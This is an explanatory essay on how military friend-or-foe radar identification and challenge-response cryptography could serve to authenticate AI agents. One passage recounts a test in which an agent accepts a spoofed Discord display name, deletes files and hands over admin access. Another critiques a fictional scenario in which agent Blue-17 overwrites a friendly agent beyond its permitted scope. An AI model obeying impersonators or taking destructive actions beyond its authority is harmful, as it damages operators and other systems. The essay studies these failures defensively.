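# Friend-or-foe identification as a model for authenticating AI agents

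## Friend-or-foe identification and AI agents that vouch for themselves

Identification friend or foe, or IFF, is a military method for recognising one's own aircraft, ships and vehicles from a distance. One party sends a question by radio, and equipment on board a friendly craft automatically sends a reply that identifies it. Air forces introduced the method around the start of the Second World War and still use later versions of it. A similar problem now arises with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision and increasingly deal with other agents over networks. An agent that gets a message from an unfamiliar sender may need to check whether the sender is on its own side before it shares a file or follows an instruction.

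### The radar problem

Radar let defenders detect aircraft long before anyone could see their markings, but it didn't show whose aircraft they were. A bomber returning home looked the same on the screen as one coming to attack. Anderson (2020), in *Protocols*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, traces identification friend or foe (IFF) to this difficulty, which grew as warplanes got faster through the 1930s and 1940s. In September 1939, three days after Britain declared war, a false alarm sent British fighters up over south-east England, and Spitfire pilots shot down two British Hurricanes, killing one of the Hurricane pilots. No German aircraft were involved in the episode, which became known as the Battle of Barking Creek.

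British researchers had anticipated the problem. Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer, filed patents on identification systems in 1935 and 1936. In 1938 his colleagues tried fitting aircraft with antennas that strengthened the radar echo at intervals, so that a friendly blip would pulse, but the effect depended too much on which way the aircraft was flying. A system nicknamed "pip-squeak" worked better, though it took a great deal of labour. The aircraft's voice radio sent a tone for 14 seconds of every minute, ground stations took bearings on it, and staff telephoned the results to the people watching the radar.

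The lasting solution was the transponder, a device that receives a signal and automatically sends one back. The first British version, in 1939, amplified the radar's own pulse and returned it, which made the blip visibly longer. A later model, the Mark III, used a separate transmitter to send the question and became the standard set of the Western Allies. From then on, the system consisted of an interrogator, which sends the question, and a transponder, which answers it. This is called cooperative identification because it works only if the other party takes part, unlike recognising a Spitfire by the shape of its wings.

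How much an answer proves depends on who else could have given it. A set that merely amplifies a pulse will work for anyone who carries it, including an enemy who has salvaged it from a wreck, so many Allied sets contained a small explosive charge to destroy them. With the German FuG 25a, ground crews set a code of ten binary digits before each flight, and the radar operator watched the blip lengthen and shorten in that pattern. The answer then depended on something a friend knew as well as something a friend carried. After civil air traffic control adopted the wartime technology in 1952, the US Air Force, according to Anderson, worried that such a widely used system would no longer be secure and began research into adding cryptography.

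Throughout these changes, IFF has remained unable to identify enemies. A reply that only a friend could give is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong code, and a light civil aircraft may carry no transponder. IFF can therefore sort radar contacts into "friend" and "unknown", but identifying an unknown contact as an enemy requires another kind of evidence.

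### What an AI agent is, and whose

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, defined an agent as software that perceives its environment and plans and carries out actions on it to achieve its goals. This definition also covers a lot of older software. The agents that have spread in the last few years run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposal for secure communication between such agents, contrasts them with conventional online services, which run a fixed procedure when another program calls them. Language-model agents reason in ordinary language, pick their tools as they go and work with other agents on multi-step tasks.

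Two organisations are usually responsible for an agent. The developer trained its model, as Anthropic trained Claude, and the operator runs the agent and gives it its task. Agents can share a developer but not an operator, or the reverse, which can cause confusion. Suppose a manufacturer runs one agent that reads incoming orders, another that checks stock and a third that writes to suppliers, whose own agents write back. The manufacturer's three agents share an operator, but they may run on models from three developers. A supplier's agent may run on the same model as one of them and still be bargaining for the other side. Agents can also belong to an authorised pool, a set of agents that some authority has admitted to work together, whoever made or runs them.

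Even the number of agents can be unclear. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of how to tell AI agents apart, asks whether seventeen running copies of Claude are one agent or seventeen. It also points out that agents are easy to copy and that systems from different companies can work together seamlessly. Unlike an air force, which knows how many aircraft it has, the operator of a few thousand short-lived agents may have only a rough idea of their number.

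### Why a name proves nothing

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is to say who it is. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) gives an example. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, received an email whose sender introduced itself as "an autonomous Claude instance, not a person operating one". The sender described a rented server, a digital wallet holding $4.75, a 24-hour deadline to increase that to $10, and rules that included never claiming to be human to anyone who sincerely asked.

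The email's claims may all have been true, but a person or an agent running on another company's model could have written the same words. The rule about honesty doesn't help, because it is as unsupported as everything else in the email. Even a sincere agent could be wrong, because what a language model states about its own origin comes from its training or its operator's instructions, and those instructions can be false. This is self-declared identity, a statement an agent or its operator makes about itself that nobody else vouches for.

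Agents can be just as credulous about the people they deal with. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a collection of case studies of agents under attack, a stranger on the chat platform Discord changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user ID was still the stranger's and refused the requests. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, went along with a system shutdown, deleted files and handed over administrator access. A single case can't show how often this happens. The trick failed in the first channel because the agent checked the ID, which Discord assigns and users cannot edit. The study suggests writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent relies on Discord rather than the stranger to establish who is speaking.

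Agents that connect to each other often have no such platform to rely on. Prakash (2026) observed in *LDP* that the leading protocols for connecting agents identify them by names, descriptions and lists of skills, the sort of information an agent's operator writes in a public profile. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used standards for logging in to websites, told the US standards agency NIST that many of the risks come from how organisations manage trust, not from flaws in encryption algorithms or credential formats. Its examples include unsigned profile data and improvised lists of approved parties. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) predicted that agent spoofing, in which one agent impersonates another, will persist for a long time where agents communicate directly, without a central service.

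Better labels would help with some of this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposed giving agents IDs, which it compared to aircraft tail numbers. An ID would let investigators link a harmful action to a particular agent and let others act against that agent. But a label alone does not prove identity. Anyone can paint a tail number on an aircraft, so air forces do not rely on tail numbers to decide which aircraft to shoot at.

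### Keys, signatures and certificates

A label becomes evidence when it comes with something an impostor could not have produced. Cryptography provides several such things, each of which proves something slightly different.

A secret key is a long random number that its holders keep to themselves. Two parties who share one can use it to recognise each other, provided they never send the key itself. Anderson's example is the small radio token that opens the barrier of a parking garage. When the driver presses the button, the token *T* sends the garage *G* its serial number, followed by an encrypted block that contains the serial number again together with a number *N*:

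*T* → *G*: *T*, {*T*, *N*}*K*

The braces mean "encrypted under the key *K*", which belongs to that token alone. The garage looks up the key for token *T*, decrypts the block and checks that the serial number inside matches. It also checks that it has never received *N* before. *N* is a nonce, a value used only once to show that the message is new. Early remote controls for cars broadcast only a fixed serial number, and by about 1995 thieves had devices that recorded the signal and replayed it once the owner had gone.

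The check on the nonce must be thorough. Anderson describes an early prepayment electricity meter, widely used in South Africa, that checked only whether the nonce on a payment code differed from the previous one. Customers found they could buy two cheap codes and enter them alternately for as long as they liked. The check is more robust if the checking party chooses the nonce and demands an answer computed from it. Modern IFF uses this method, called challenge and response.

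Anyone who can check an answer with a shared key can also forge one, so if a thousand agents hold the same key, any of them can impersonate any other. Digital signatures avoid this by using two mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key and uses it to sign messages. Others can use the public key to check a signature but not to make one. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, so a valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text.

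A signature does not identify the signer, so the checker also needs a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a certain public key belongs to a certain person, company or machine. A certificate is one kind of credential, meaning data that lets its holder prove a stated fact, such as membership of an authorised pool. Certificates are usually not secret, but an impostor gains nothing by copying one, because the checker will also ask for a fresh signature, which only the holder of the private key can make. The checker now relies on the issuer to be careful in deciding whom to certify and in cancelling certificates when keys leak.

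None of this reveals what program is using the key. Attestation, a signed statement about the software running on a machine, is meant to show that. The statement often comes from a special chip, which typically records a fingerprint of each piece of software as the machine starts up. A remote party then compares the signed fingerprints with the ones it expects.

### The NATO cyber-defence agents

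The clearest published link between IFF and software agents comes from military research that predates today's language-model agents. Between 2016 and 2019, a NATO research group with scientists from 11 countries worked on designing what it called autonomous intelligent cyber-defence agents. The group assumed that enemy malware would get into computers aboard military vehicles, ships and drones, and that jamming or radio silence would often cut those computers off from human experts. Software on board would then have to find and fight the malware alone. If it could reach other agents, it might ask them for help, but it would first have to know which ones were friendly.

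The report of the group's 2017 workshop, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), called for ways to create trust relationships between agents, to break them and to detect violations. In *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, Théron and Kott (2019) borrowed the language of IFF, listing "Friend or foe? Ping, trust and social dynamics" among twelve open research challenges. They wrote that an agent may meet an unknown agent, or receive a signal from one, and must judge whether it can safely cooperate. They discussed the problem in only two sentences, and the second just calls for suitable protocols and trust evaluations.

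The group's main design document, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018), which the US Army Research Laboratory issued in revised form in September 2019, says more. It also lists "identification (friend or foe)" as a research challenge, next to the problem of new entrants and defectors in a swarm. It outlines a conventional answer in which friendly forces share a naming scheme and hold some secret keys in advance, and agents authenticate each other before they cooperate. It gives few details. Its passage on authentication names two standards as examples, AES-256, a cipher, and TCG Opal, a specification for self-encrypting storage drives. Neither establishes who is at the other end of a connection. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, can do so with certificates, but a later passage on communication recommends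 it for keeping messages confidential and unaltered. Kott and colleagues call the establishment of trust a prerequisite of authentication and leave most of its design to future work.

The most instructive part is a short fictional scenario from *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019), excerpted in the design document. Blue agents are friendly and Red agents are hostile. Blue-17 guards a single device on a battlefield network, and malware called Red-35 gets into the device a tenth of a second into the story. Blue-17 detects suspicious activity almost at once and sends an encrypted request for instructions to its command node. After three seconds without a reply, it asks two fellow agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23. At ten seconds it stops waiting, and at twelve it diverts Red-35's traffic into a decoy system on its own judgement. At 23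 seconds a reply arrives from Blue-23 with a timestamp and a signature, but the signature fails the check. Within about five seconds, Blue-17 has quarantined Blue-23's software and begun overwriting it with a copy of itself.

When Blue-17 hears nothing from three friends, it sensibly attributes the silence to bad communications and carries on. It treats Blue-23's failed signature far more harshly. It first concludes that Blue-23 "may be compromised", and in the next step it has "discovered" that Blue-23 is compromised, though nothing in between could have settled the question. A failed signature shows only that the message did not arrive as the holder of Blue-23's key signed it. Interference on a jammed radio link, an outdated key, or a message that somebody else sent under Blue-23's name could each cause that. In any of those cases, Blue-17 has destroyed a healthy friend. It has also broken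 the rules in the main text of the design document, which allow an agent to take destructive action only on the computer where it resides.

The scenario leaves out the opposite mistake, trusting a compromised agent. Malware that controlled Blue-23 and could use its key would have signed its reply correctly, and Blue-17 would have had no reason to reject the advice. De Lucia and colleagues meant the story to illustrate the difficulties. They add that an agent with this much autonomy must be highly confident before it acts, and that a false alarm could cut off communications a mission depends on.

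In the design document's appendix on security and trust, Kott and colleagues do consider friendly agents that have fallen under enemy control. Such an agent could feed false information to the others and so shape what they learn and do. An enemy could also create agents with fake identities and have them join in the group's decisions. As defences, Kott and colleagues propose hardware protection for keys, attestation, and reputation scores based on how an agent behaves. They acknowledge that attestation cannot reveal an attack on a program that is already running, because the chip takes its fingerprints when the machine starts. The gap is arguably wider for today's agents, because a language-model agent takes instructions from text it reads while it works, and start-up fingerprints don't cover that text.

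Later work from the same circle has not taken the friend-or-foe question much further. An international working group continued the work after the NATO project and had a prototype and a book by 2023. In the book's introduction, Kott notes that a team of agents must have some way to "admit (or not) new members", and that an agent should not deceive its friends. The book has a chapter on detecting hostile agents and another on negotiating with friendly ones, but none of the chapters Kott previews is about how an agent establishes that another agent is friendly.

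The comparison is rare outside this circle. Some designers of drone swarms put friend-or-foe information in every message and have likened their schemes to IFF, although they use different cryptography and their agents are aircraft. No published work seems to develop the comparison in detail for agents that run on language models. People who write about identity for those agents tend to start from website logins and public registries, which were built to establish who someone is rather than whether they are on one's own side.

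An AI agent might be able to find out whether a stranger belongs to the same developer, operator or authorised pool, without taking the stranger's word for it, by asking a question that only a holder of the right key can answer. A valid answer shows that the stranger is a friend only if five conditions hold: the right key produced the answer, the answer is fresh, it came from the party that received the question, only authorised members hold the keys, and those members are acting for their own side. The Blue-23 scenario calls the last condition into question, and the history of IFF offers lessons about all five.

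## How a challenge and response proves possession of a key

A friend that identifies itself by sending a password over the radio also gives the password to anyone listening. Early IFF codes had this weakness. Air forces avoided it by sending a different question each time that only a friend's equipment could answer, and computer networks have used the same method for decades.

### Fixed codes

Early IFF systems identified an aircraft by a serial number or a "code of the day", which left them "wide open to spoofing", according to Anderson's *Electronic and Information Warfare* (2020), another chapter of *Security Engineering*. An enemy who intercepted one reply could repeat it until the code changed.

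In the Mark X, a system from the early 1950s, the interrogator sent two radio pulses. The gap between them (3, 5 or 8 microseconds) selected one of three questions, or modes, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993). The basic version answered two of the modes with a single pulse, according to *Identification Equipment*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual. Any transmitter on the right frequency could produce that reply. An add-on, the Selective Identification Feature, made room for twelve pulses between a pair that marked the start and end of the reply. Each could be present or absent, giving 2¹², or 4,096, possible codes. The crew set their code with thumbwheels, as four digits from 0 to 7. Operators could now tell one friendly aircraft from another, but the code stayed the same until somebody turned the wheels.

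Airliners still answer air traffic control with fixed codes of this kind, such as 7700 for an emergency. Fixed codes suit that job because pilots want controllers to know who they are and seldom have a reason to pose as somebody else.

An impostor can guess a fixed code or record it, and a longer code prevents only the guessing. In *Protocols*, Anderson gives the example of early remote car keys, which used codes of 16 binary digits, or bits. There are 65,536 such codes, so a thief who tries them one after another will find the right one after an average of about 32,768 attempts. At ten attempts a second, this takes about 55 minutes. In a car park with a hundred such cars in range, the thief only has to match one of them, which takes less than a minute on average. A pool of agents, each with its own fixed code, would have the same problem, since every new agent would give an impostor one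 more code to match.

The manufacturers responded by doubling the length to 32 bits and advertising "over 4 billion codes". Guessing at ten attempts a second would take nearly seven years on average. But each car still had only one or two codes, so a thief with a recording device could open it as easily as before.

### A new question every time

To defeat recordings, the right answer has to be different each time. Let *I* be the interrogator, *A* an aircraft and *K* a secret key that both of them hold. In its simplest form, the exchange has two messages:

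*I* → *A*: *N*

*A* → *I*: {*N*}*K*

In the first message, the interrogator sends the challenge *N*, a new random number. *N* is a nonce, like the number in the parking-garage token's message, but here the interrogator picks it. The aircraft's transponder encrypts *N* under the key *K* and sends back the result, which the braces represent. The interrogator encrypts *N* with its own copy of *K* and accepts the answer if the two results match, so neither side ever transmits the key.

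Suppose the interrogator sends 52,901 and the correct answer under that key is 17,338. An enemy who is listening records both numbers. The next challenge is 8,460, and its correct answer is 60,215, so replaying 17,338 fails. With a good cipher, knowing the answer to one challenge doesn't help anyone work out the answer to another, even if the two challenges differ by a single digit.

Car makers use nearly the same exchange in engine immobilisers, which became compulsory for new cars in Europe in 1995. The engine controller sends a random number to a chip in the key, and the chip returns its serial number, followed by the serial number and the random number encrypted together. The controller's radio signal also powers the chip, so the exchange works even when the key's battery is flat.

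The nonce can come from the questioner, or it can be a counter or the current time, and each choice has drawbacks. A counter gets out of step if somebody presses the token's button when the lock is out of range. One common product therefore accepts any count up to 16 ahead of the last one, and on a second press accepts a count up to 32,767 ahead. Anderson points out that an attacker with six well-chosen recordings can break this product completely.

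Timestamps need accurate clocks. Bretheim, in *Cryptographic Authentication of Navigation Protocols* (2005), considered an aircraft that listens to a radio beacon but can't send it a challenge. If the beacon signs each message together with the time *t*, a valid signature shows that the present time is *t* or later. An aircraft with a clock accurate to a few milliseconds can use *t* to reject older recordings, but without a clock it can trust, it can't tell a new message from an old one.

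A challenge avoids both difficulties, because the questioner only has to store the number it just sent. But it requires a two-way link and another party willing to answer.

### Mode 4 and Mode 5

The US military began work on an encrypted form of IFF in 1954. This became Mode 4 of the Mark XII system, which came into service in the 1960s. A Mode 4 interrogation starts with four pulses that synchronise the equipment, followed by up to 32 that carry an encrypted challenge. The interrogator sends a different challenge each time, typically about 250 a second. The transponder first checks that the challenge is a valid friendly one, to avoid answering enemy interrogators. It then replies with three pulses.

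That reply encodes its answer in the delay before its three pulses start. The Office of Technology Assessment describes 16 possible delays, which matches the four-bit response in Anderson's account, since four bits can take 16 values. An impostor who picks a delay at random therefore has a one in 16 chance of being right. Anderson explains that longer messages would have forced the radar to send its pulses less often and made it less accurate.

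Mark XII compensates for the short answers by sending many challenges, 12 to 20 in a series according to *Electronic and Information Warfare*. The chance of guessing twelve answers in a row is 1 in 16¹², or about one in 281 trillion. In the original equipment, an operator judged the replies on a screen, which plotted each one offset from the centre by the difference between the actual answer and the correct one. A friend's replies clustered near the middle and lit it up, while an impostor's were scattered or missing. The operator could presumably still recognise a friend when interference had spoiled a few of its replies.

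The series also makes recordings less useful. Suppose the challenges were random 32-bit numbers and an enemy had spent an hour recording 900,000 of them with their answers. A new challenge would match a recorded one about once in 4,800 times. The enemy could occasionally answer a challenge correctly from the recording, but would have almost no chance of answering twelve in a row.

The Office of Technology Assessment listed recorded replies, along with guessed ones, among the ways an enemy might try to fool the Mark XII. A new key makes old recordings useless, but changing keys was slow. Mode 4 changed its code once a day, and crews had to set the new values mechanically from printed lists. In the late 1960s, the US Navy flight-tested TACIT, a system that changed codes so quickly that a recording would be out of date before an enemy could send it. The Mark XV, a planned successor to the Mark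 XII, would have done the same, with every transponder in a region or even the world switching codes in step, perhaps once a second. A computer in each set would have generated the sequence of codes from a single starting key. The system would have needed at least 17,000 sets, all with closely matching clocks. The Pentagon cancelled it in December 1990 because of its complexity and cost.

The idea eventually entered service with Mode 5. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a replacement for Mode 4 in 1995, and NATO adopted Mode 5 as its standard in 2002. European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) reports that Mode 5 codes change every few seconds according to the time of day. Whether an answer is fresh therefore depends partly on clocks, and a friendly aircraft whose clock is wrong may fail to answer correctly. One encryption unit, General Dynamics Mission Systems'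 *KIV-78A IFF Crypto Appliqué*, supplies the time of day to the rest of the equipment and can store up to three months of encrypted keys.

Mode 5 differs from Mode 4 in other ways too. It uses spread-spectrum signals, which scatter each pulse over a wide band of frequencies, making it harder for an enemy to detect or jam. Replies can include the aircraft's identity and satellite-navigation position, both encrypted. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF*, a 2013 report from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes a random delay that keeps closely spaced aircraft's replies from overlapping. It also describes a final question that a combat aircraft or missile battery can send just before firing. This question can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby.

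The changeover from Mode 4 to Mode 5 took a long time. The US National Security Agency, which approves military encryption, had already withdrawn its approval of Mode 4 by the time DOT&E's fiscal year 2004 report, *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, came out. NATO didn't retire Mode 4 until 30 June 2020, and some countries outside the alliance, including India and South Africa, were still using it in 2022. Mode 5 needs new equipment on every ship and aircraft. Software agents should be able to change their cryptography much faster, although every organisation in a shared pool would have to do so.

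The frequencies, the pulse patterns of Mode 4 and the general features of Mode 5 are public, but the military ciphers and keys are secret. The civil modes need no secret keys. DSCA's *Information on Identification, Friend or Foe (IFF) Systems* (2011), a memo from the Pentagon agency that oversees arms sales to allies, made release of the Mode 5 technical standards subject to US and NATO disclosure rules. Foreign buyers had to get their Mode 4 keys through a controlling authority. Outsiders therefore can't test how well Mode 5 would resist a skilled attacker, and the two-message exchange above is a textbook simplification of what its transponders do. Designers of AI agents can instead choose from published ciphers that independent experts have studied for years.

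### Shared keys and signatures

Because the interrogator and the aircraft share a key, an enemy who captures an interrogator can answer like a friend. Public-key signatures, which originated partly in IFF, avoid this weakness.

In the spring of 1975, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie was thinking about how a digital document could carry a signature. He told Communications of the ACM that one of his starting points was IFF, in which a radar challenges an aircraft and expects a correctly encrypted response. A challenge already protected against eavesdroppers, but Diffie also wanted protection against a thief who stole the checker's records. That required a response the checker could verify but not produce.

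A digital signature provides this. Diffie and Hellman proposed the idea in 1976, in *New Directions in Cryptography*, as a replacement for the written signature on a contract. Diffie explained in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* that the breakthrough was to separate the ability to encrypt from the ability to decrypt, which is why there are two linked keys.

With signatures, the challenge stays the same and only the answer changes. If agent *B* is questioning agent *A*, the exchange becomes:

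*B* → *A*: *N*

*A* → *B*: certificate of *A*, signature of *A* on *N*

*B* checks the certificate and then uses the public key in it to check the signature on *N*. A valid signature shows that somebody used *A*'s private key after *B* sent the challenge, because nobody could have known *N* before then. An attacker who later hacks *B* will find only public keys for the agents *B* checks, and can't use these keys to impersonate those agents. *B* can also show the signed answer to a third party as evidence. An answer made with a shared key would not convince anyone else, because *B* could have produced it itself.

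Signatures are longer than shared-key answers and slower to compute. Omura listed aircraft identification among the uses of digital signatures in 1990, but a common modern type of signature takes up 512 bits, and a Mode 4 reply has room for only four. These differences matter for a radar that sends hundreds of questions a second, but far less for two agents on a computer network, where 512 bits is a tiny message.

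### From a valid answer to a friend

Anderson imagines sending a challenge *N* and getting the encrypted answer {*N*}*K* back within 20 milliseconds. A radio signal travels just under 3,730 miles in that time, so somebody with the key *K* must be within about 2,000 miles. "But that's all you know", he writes. Any further conclusion needs a further assumption. If the questioner's own equipment did not compute the answer, somebody else has the key. If every copy of the key is also inside secure equipment that works properly, and the encrypted answer includes the call sign *B*, the aircraft with that call sign is probably within 2,000 miles, though this doesn't establish what its pilot intends to do.

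The five conditions for treating a valid answer as proof of a friend can be written as the premises of an argument:

1. The right key produced the answer.
2. The answer is fresh.
3. The answer comes from the party being questioned.
4. Only authorised members hold such keys.
5. The member that answered is acting for its own side.

Therefore, the party being questioned is a friend.

If one premise is false, the answer no longer proves that the stranger is a friend, though the stranger may still be one. An enemy might pass the question to a real friend and return that friend's answer, which would be fresh and made with the right key. A thief might have copied a key, or malware might have taken over the agent that holds it. In all three cases, the answer would pass the cryptographic check.

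Cryptography can establish that the right key produced the answer and that the answer is fresh. Without the key, an impostor can only guess, and each extra bit in the answer halves the chance of guessing correctly. The questioner rules out old answers by making each challenge unpredictable and never repeating one. Both protections work with shared keys and with signatures.

Challenge-response systems depend on the key being hard to find, because anyone who has it can correctly answer any new challenge, however random. Researchers or thieves broke all the main immobiliser and remote-entry systems for cars between 2005 and 2015, often because of weak keys or ciphers. One widely used chip had a 40-bit key, and Stephen Bono and colleagues found in 2005 that they could recover it from two recorded responses by trying every possibility. In a later version of the chip, Hyundai's keys had only 24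 bits of randomness, or about 17 million possibilities, and Toyota derived its keys from a serial number that an attacker could read.

If a designer avoids these mistakes, the remaining doubts are mostly about the other three premises. Suppose an impostor has a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing an answer, but one key in a thousand is in the wrong hands. A longer answer would make guessing harder but leave the questioner hardly any safer. Keeping track of keys, or finding out which members have changed sides, requires other methods.

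### The same exchange in software

Challenge and response also works without radar or aircraft. A web server can send a browser a nonce, and the browser returns a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the nonce, the user's password and the address of the page. Internet telephone systems use the same method to recognise callers. Banks give customers small devices that turn a number from the bank into a code for logging in. The US Defense Department announced in 2007 that a login system based on its staff smartcard, the Common Access Card, had cut network intrusions by 46% in a year. That is the department's own figure, and other security measures may have contributed, but the method clearly works on a large scale.

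AI agents can use a challenge and response in the same way. Suppose the manufacturer's stock-checking agent gets a message from an agent that claims to read orders for the same company. The stock agent's software sends a random challenge and asks for a signature. The other agent's software signs the challenge and returns it with a certificate from the manufacturer. If the signature and certificate are valid, the stock agent knows that whoever answered could use a key the manufacturer had certified.

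Ordinary code around the language model can choose the challenge, make the signature and check the result, so the model doesn't need to do any of the mathematics. The code can also keep the private key out of the text the model reads, since a cleverly worded request might cause the model to reveal a key included there. A valid response therefore shows that the responding software can use the key, and the responses will still be valid if the operator replaces the model but leaves the key in place.

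Software also avoids some of the limits that shaped IFF. An agent can send a challenge of 128 bits or more, so it will practically never pick the same number twice. With a full-length signature, a single exchange is enough to make a successful guess practically impossible.

Agents can be copied, which creates a risk that aircraft don't have. If an operator starts two copies of an agent from the same saved state, their random-number generators may produce the same challenges unless each copy gets fresh randomness when it starts. An eavesdropper could then record an answer given to one copy and replay it to the other. Challenges based on a counter can also repeat, because restoring an agent from a backup restores the old count. Operators can prevent both problems by having the host machine supply new random numbers for every challenge.

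## Relayed and reflected answers

An impostor who lacks the key can answer a challenge correctly by getting a real friend to work out the answer. This violates the third premise, that the answer comes from the party being questioned, and a plain challenge and response does not enforce that premise.

### MIG-in-the-middle

The standard example is a war story that Anderson heard from a South African Air Force officer and retells in *Protocols*. In the late 1980s, South African troops were fighting in northern Namibia and southern Angola. Their air force bombed targets in Angola to support UNITA, the Angolan movement that South Africa wanted in power, and also had to stop Angola and its Cuban allies from bombing Namibia.

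According to the officer, several Cuban MIG fighters loitered just north of the South African air-defence belt until a flight of South African Impala bombers attacked a target in Angola. The MIGs then turned sharply and flew openly into the belt, where the air defences sent them IFF challenges. The MIGs relayed the challenges to Angolan air-defence batteries, which transmitted them at one of the Impalas. The Impala's transponder answered automatically, and the answer went back to the MIGs. They sent it on to the South Africans, who let the MIGs through. The MIGs' raid killed a number of conscripts at a camp in northern Namibia.

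After the story appeared in the first edition of Anderson's textbook, a former officer in the South African Communications Security Agency disputed its details. He told Anderson that the air force's IFF equipment did not yet use cryptography and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory, so any electronic trickery must have been more primitive. Either point would damage the story, because an Impala with its transponder off could not have replied to a challenge, and without cryptography the Cubans could simply have recorded an old reply and repeated it.

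Anderson doesn't settle the dispute. Other people have told him that similar tricks mattered in Korea, Vietnam and several Middle Eastern conflicts. He calls the story "part of the folklore" and keeps it because it illustrates the attack well. That seems fair. The two officers' conflicting accounts are weak evidence of what happened in Namibia, but thieves and fraudsters have since shown that the method works by using it on cars and bank accounts.

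With *I* for the interrogator, *M* for the MIG and *A* for the friendly aircraft, and leaving out the ground batteries, the exchange is:

*I* → *M*: *N*

*M* → *A*: *N*

*A* → *M*: {*N*}*K*

*M* → *I*: {*N*}*K*

The first two premises hold. *A* computed the answer with the right key, and the answer is fresh because *A* computed it after *I* chose the challenge. Stronger encryption wouldn't help, because *M* isn't attacking the encryption. It never learns the key and doesn't need to understand either message, so it could relay a 512-bit answer just as it relays a four-bit one. Anderson quotes the mathematician John Conway on a similar method in postal chess. Someone can get at least a draw against a grandmaster by playing two at once, playing white against one and black against the other, and relaying the moves between them.

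Criminals relay answers this way to attack bank customers who log in with a code calculator. A fake website prompts the customer to log in and simultaneously opens a session with the real bank. The site then shows the customer the bank's challenge, and the customer's own device supplies the right response.

### Reflection

A questioner's own side can also supply the answer. Anderson imagines an air force that takes the challenge units its anti-aircraft gunners use and fits one in each fighter-bomber. Every aircraft can now both ask and answer under the same key. A fighter *F* challenges an enemy bomber *B*, which sends the challenge on to the fighter's wingman, *F′*:

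*F* → *B*: *N*

*B* → *F′*: *N*

*F′* → *B*: {*N*}*K*

*B* → *F*: {*N*}*K*

The wingman's equipment receives a valid challenge and answers it. The usual fix is to include the responder's name in the encrypted answer, so that a friendly bomber would have to reply with {*B*, *N*}*K*. The wingman's equipment uses its own name and replies with {*F′*, *N*}*K*. The enemy can't change the name without the key, so when *F* decrypts the answer, it finds its wingman's name and rejects the answer. *F* must also recognise its own challenges, or the bomber could send one straight back and get *F* to answer it.

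The name works here because the fighter's pilot knows that the aircraft ahead isn't the wingman. It would have helped less against the MIGs, because gunners looking at an unidentified blip don't know which call sign to expect, and the relayed answer would have contained the call sign of a real Impala on a real mission. To detect the relay, the gunners would have needed to know where that Impala was. Mode 5 allows a reply to include a position, which should expose such a relay because coordinates over Angola wouldn't match the blip.

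Agents are exposed to reflection because most of them both issue and answer challenges. If an operator runs a hundred copies of an agent with one shared key, an impostor can pass a challenge from one copy to another and return the answer. If each copy has its own certified key, the signature shows which copy answered. The questioner still has to check that this is the copy it meant to question, and a program that checks only whether the certificate is valid will accept the relayed answer.

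### Timing the answer

Air forces also have a physical defence. Anderson writes that the Mark XII system makes relays difficult by using direction and time of flight. A directional antenna accepts an answer only from the direction of the radar blip. A MIG that retransmits the answer itself can pass that test, but the extra distance the signal travels is much harder to hide.

Suppose the radar echo shows the MIG 50 miles from the interrogator. A challenge and direct answer make a 100-mile round trip in about 0.54 milliseconds. If the MIG has to fetch the answer from an Impala 100 miles further on, the signals travel 300 miles and take 1.6 milliseconds. The answer then seems to come from an aircraft 150 miles away, where the radar shows nothing. The MIG can't shorten this delay, because radio signals travel at the speed of light.

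In general, if an answer arrives after a time *t*, and computing it took a time *p*, the holder of the key can be no further away than

*d* = *c*(*t* − *p*) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 186,000 miles a second. Anderson's answer within 20 milliseconds gives a limit of 1,865 miles if the computation took no time at all, which he rounds to 2,000. A circle of that radius around London takes in both Moscow and Marrakesh. The limit also applies only to whoever holds the key, and the party that delivered the answer may be a relay somewhere in between. Each millisecond that the questioner can't account for adds 93 miles, so a useful limit requires an answer that takes almost no time to compute.

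In 1993, the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum designed a method, known as distance bounding, that would let a cash machine check that a customer's smartcard was in front of it. The card first picks a string of secret random bits and commits to them, so that it can't change them later. The machine then sends random bits one at a time. The card combines each one with the next secret bit, which takes almost no time, and returns the result immediately. The machine times every round. At the end, the card reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.

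A relay close to the machine can't wait for the distant card's answers, because they would arrive too late. It can guess the machine's bits and send the guesses to the card in advance, but then the card signs a record of the guesses instead of the real bits. The relay would have to guess every bit correctly, and the chance of that over 20 rounds is about one in a million.

Car makers ignored this work when they extended the range of the challenge and response used in their engine immobilisers, so that a car would unlock as its owner walked up with the key in a pocket. Anderson describes how thieves exploit this by placing one relay device by the front door of the house and another by the car. If the key is on the hall table, the car opens. After falling for many years, the number of vehicles stolen in the UK rose by 56% in 2017 and by a further 9% in 2018. Relays weren't the only cause, and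 the figures don't measure how much of the rise was due to them, because about half of the high-value thefts seem to have involved a device that thieves plugged into the car's diagnostic port.

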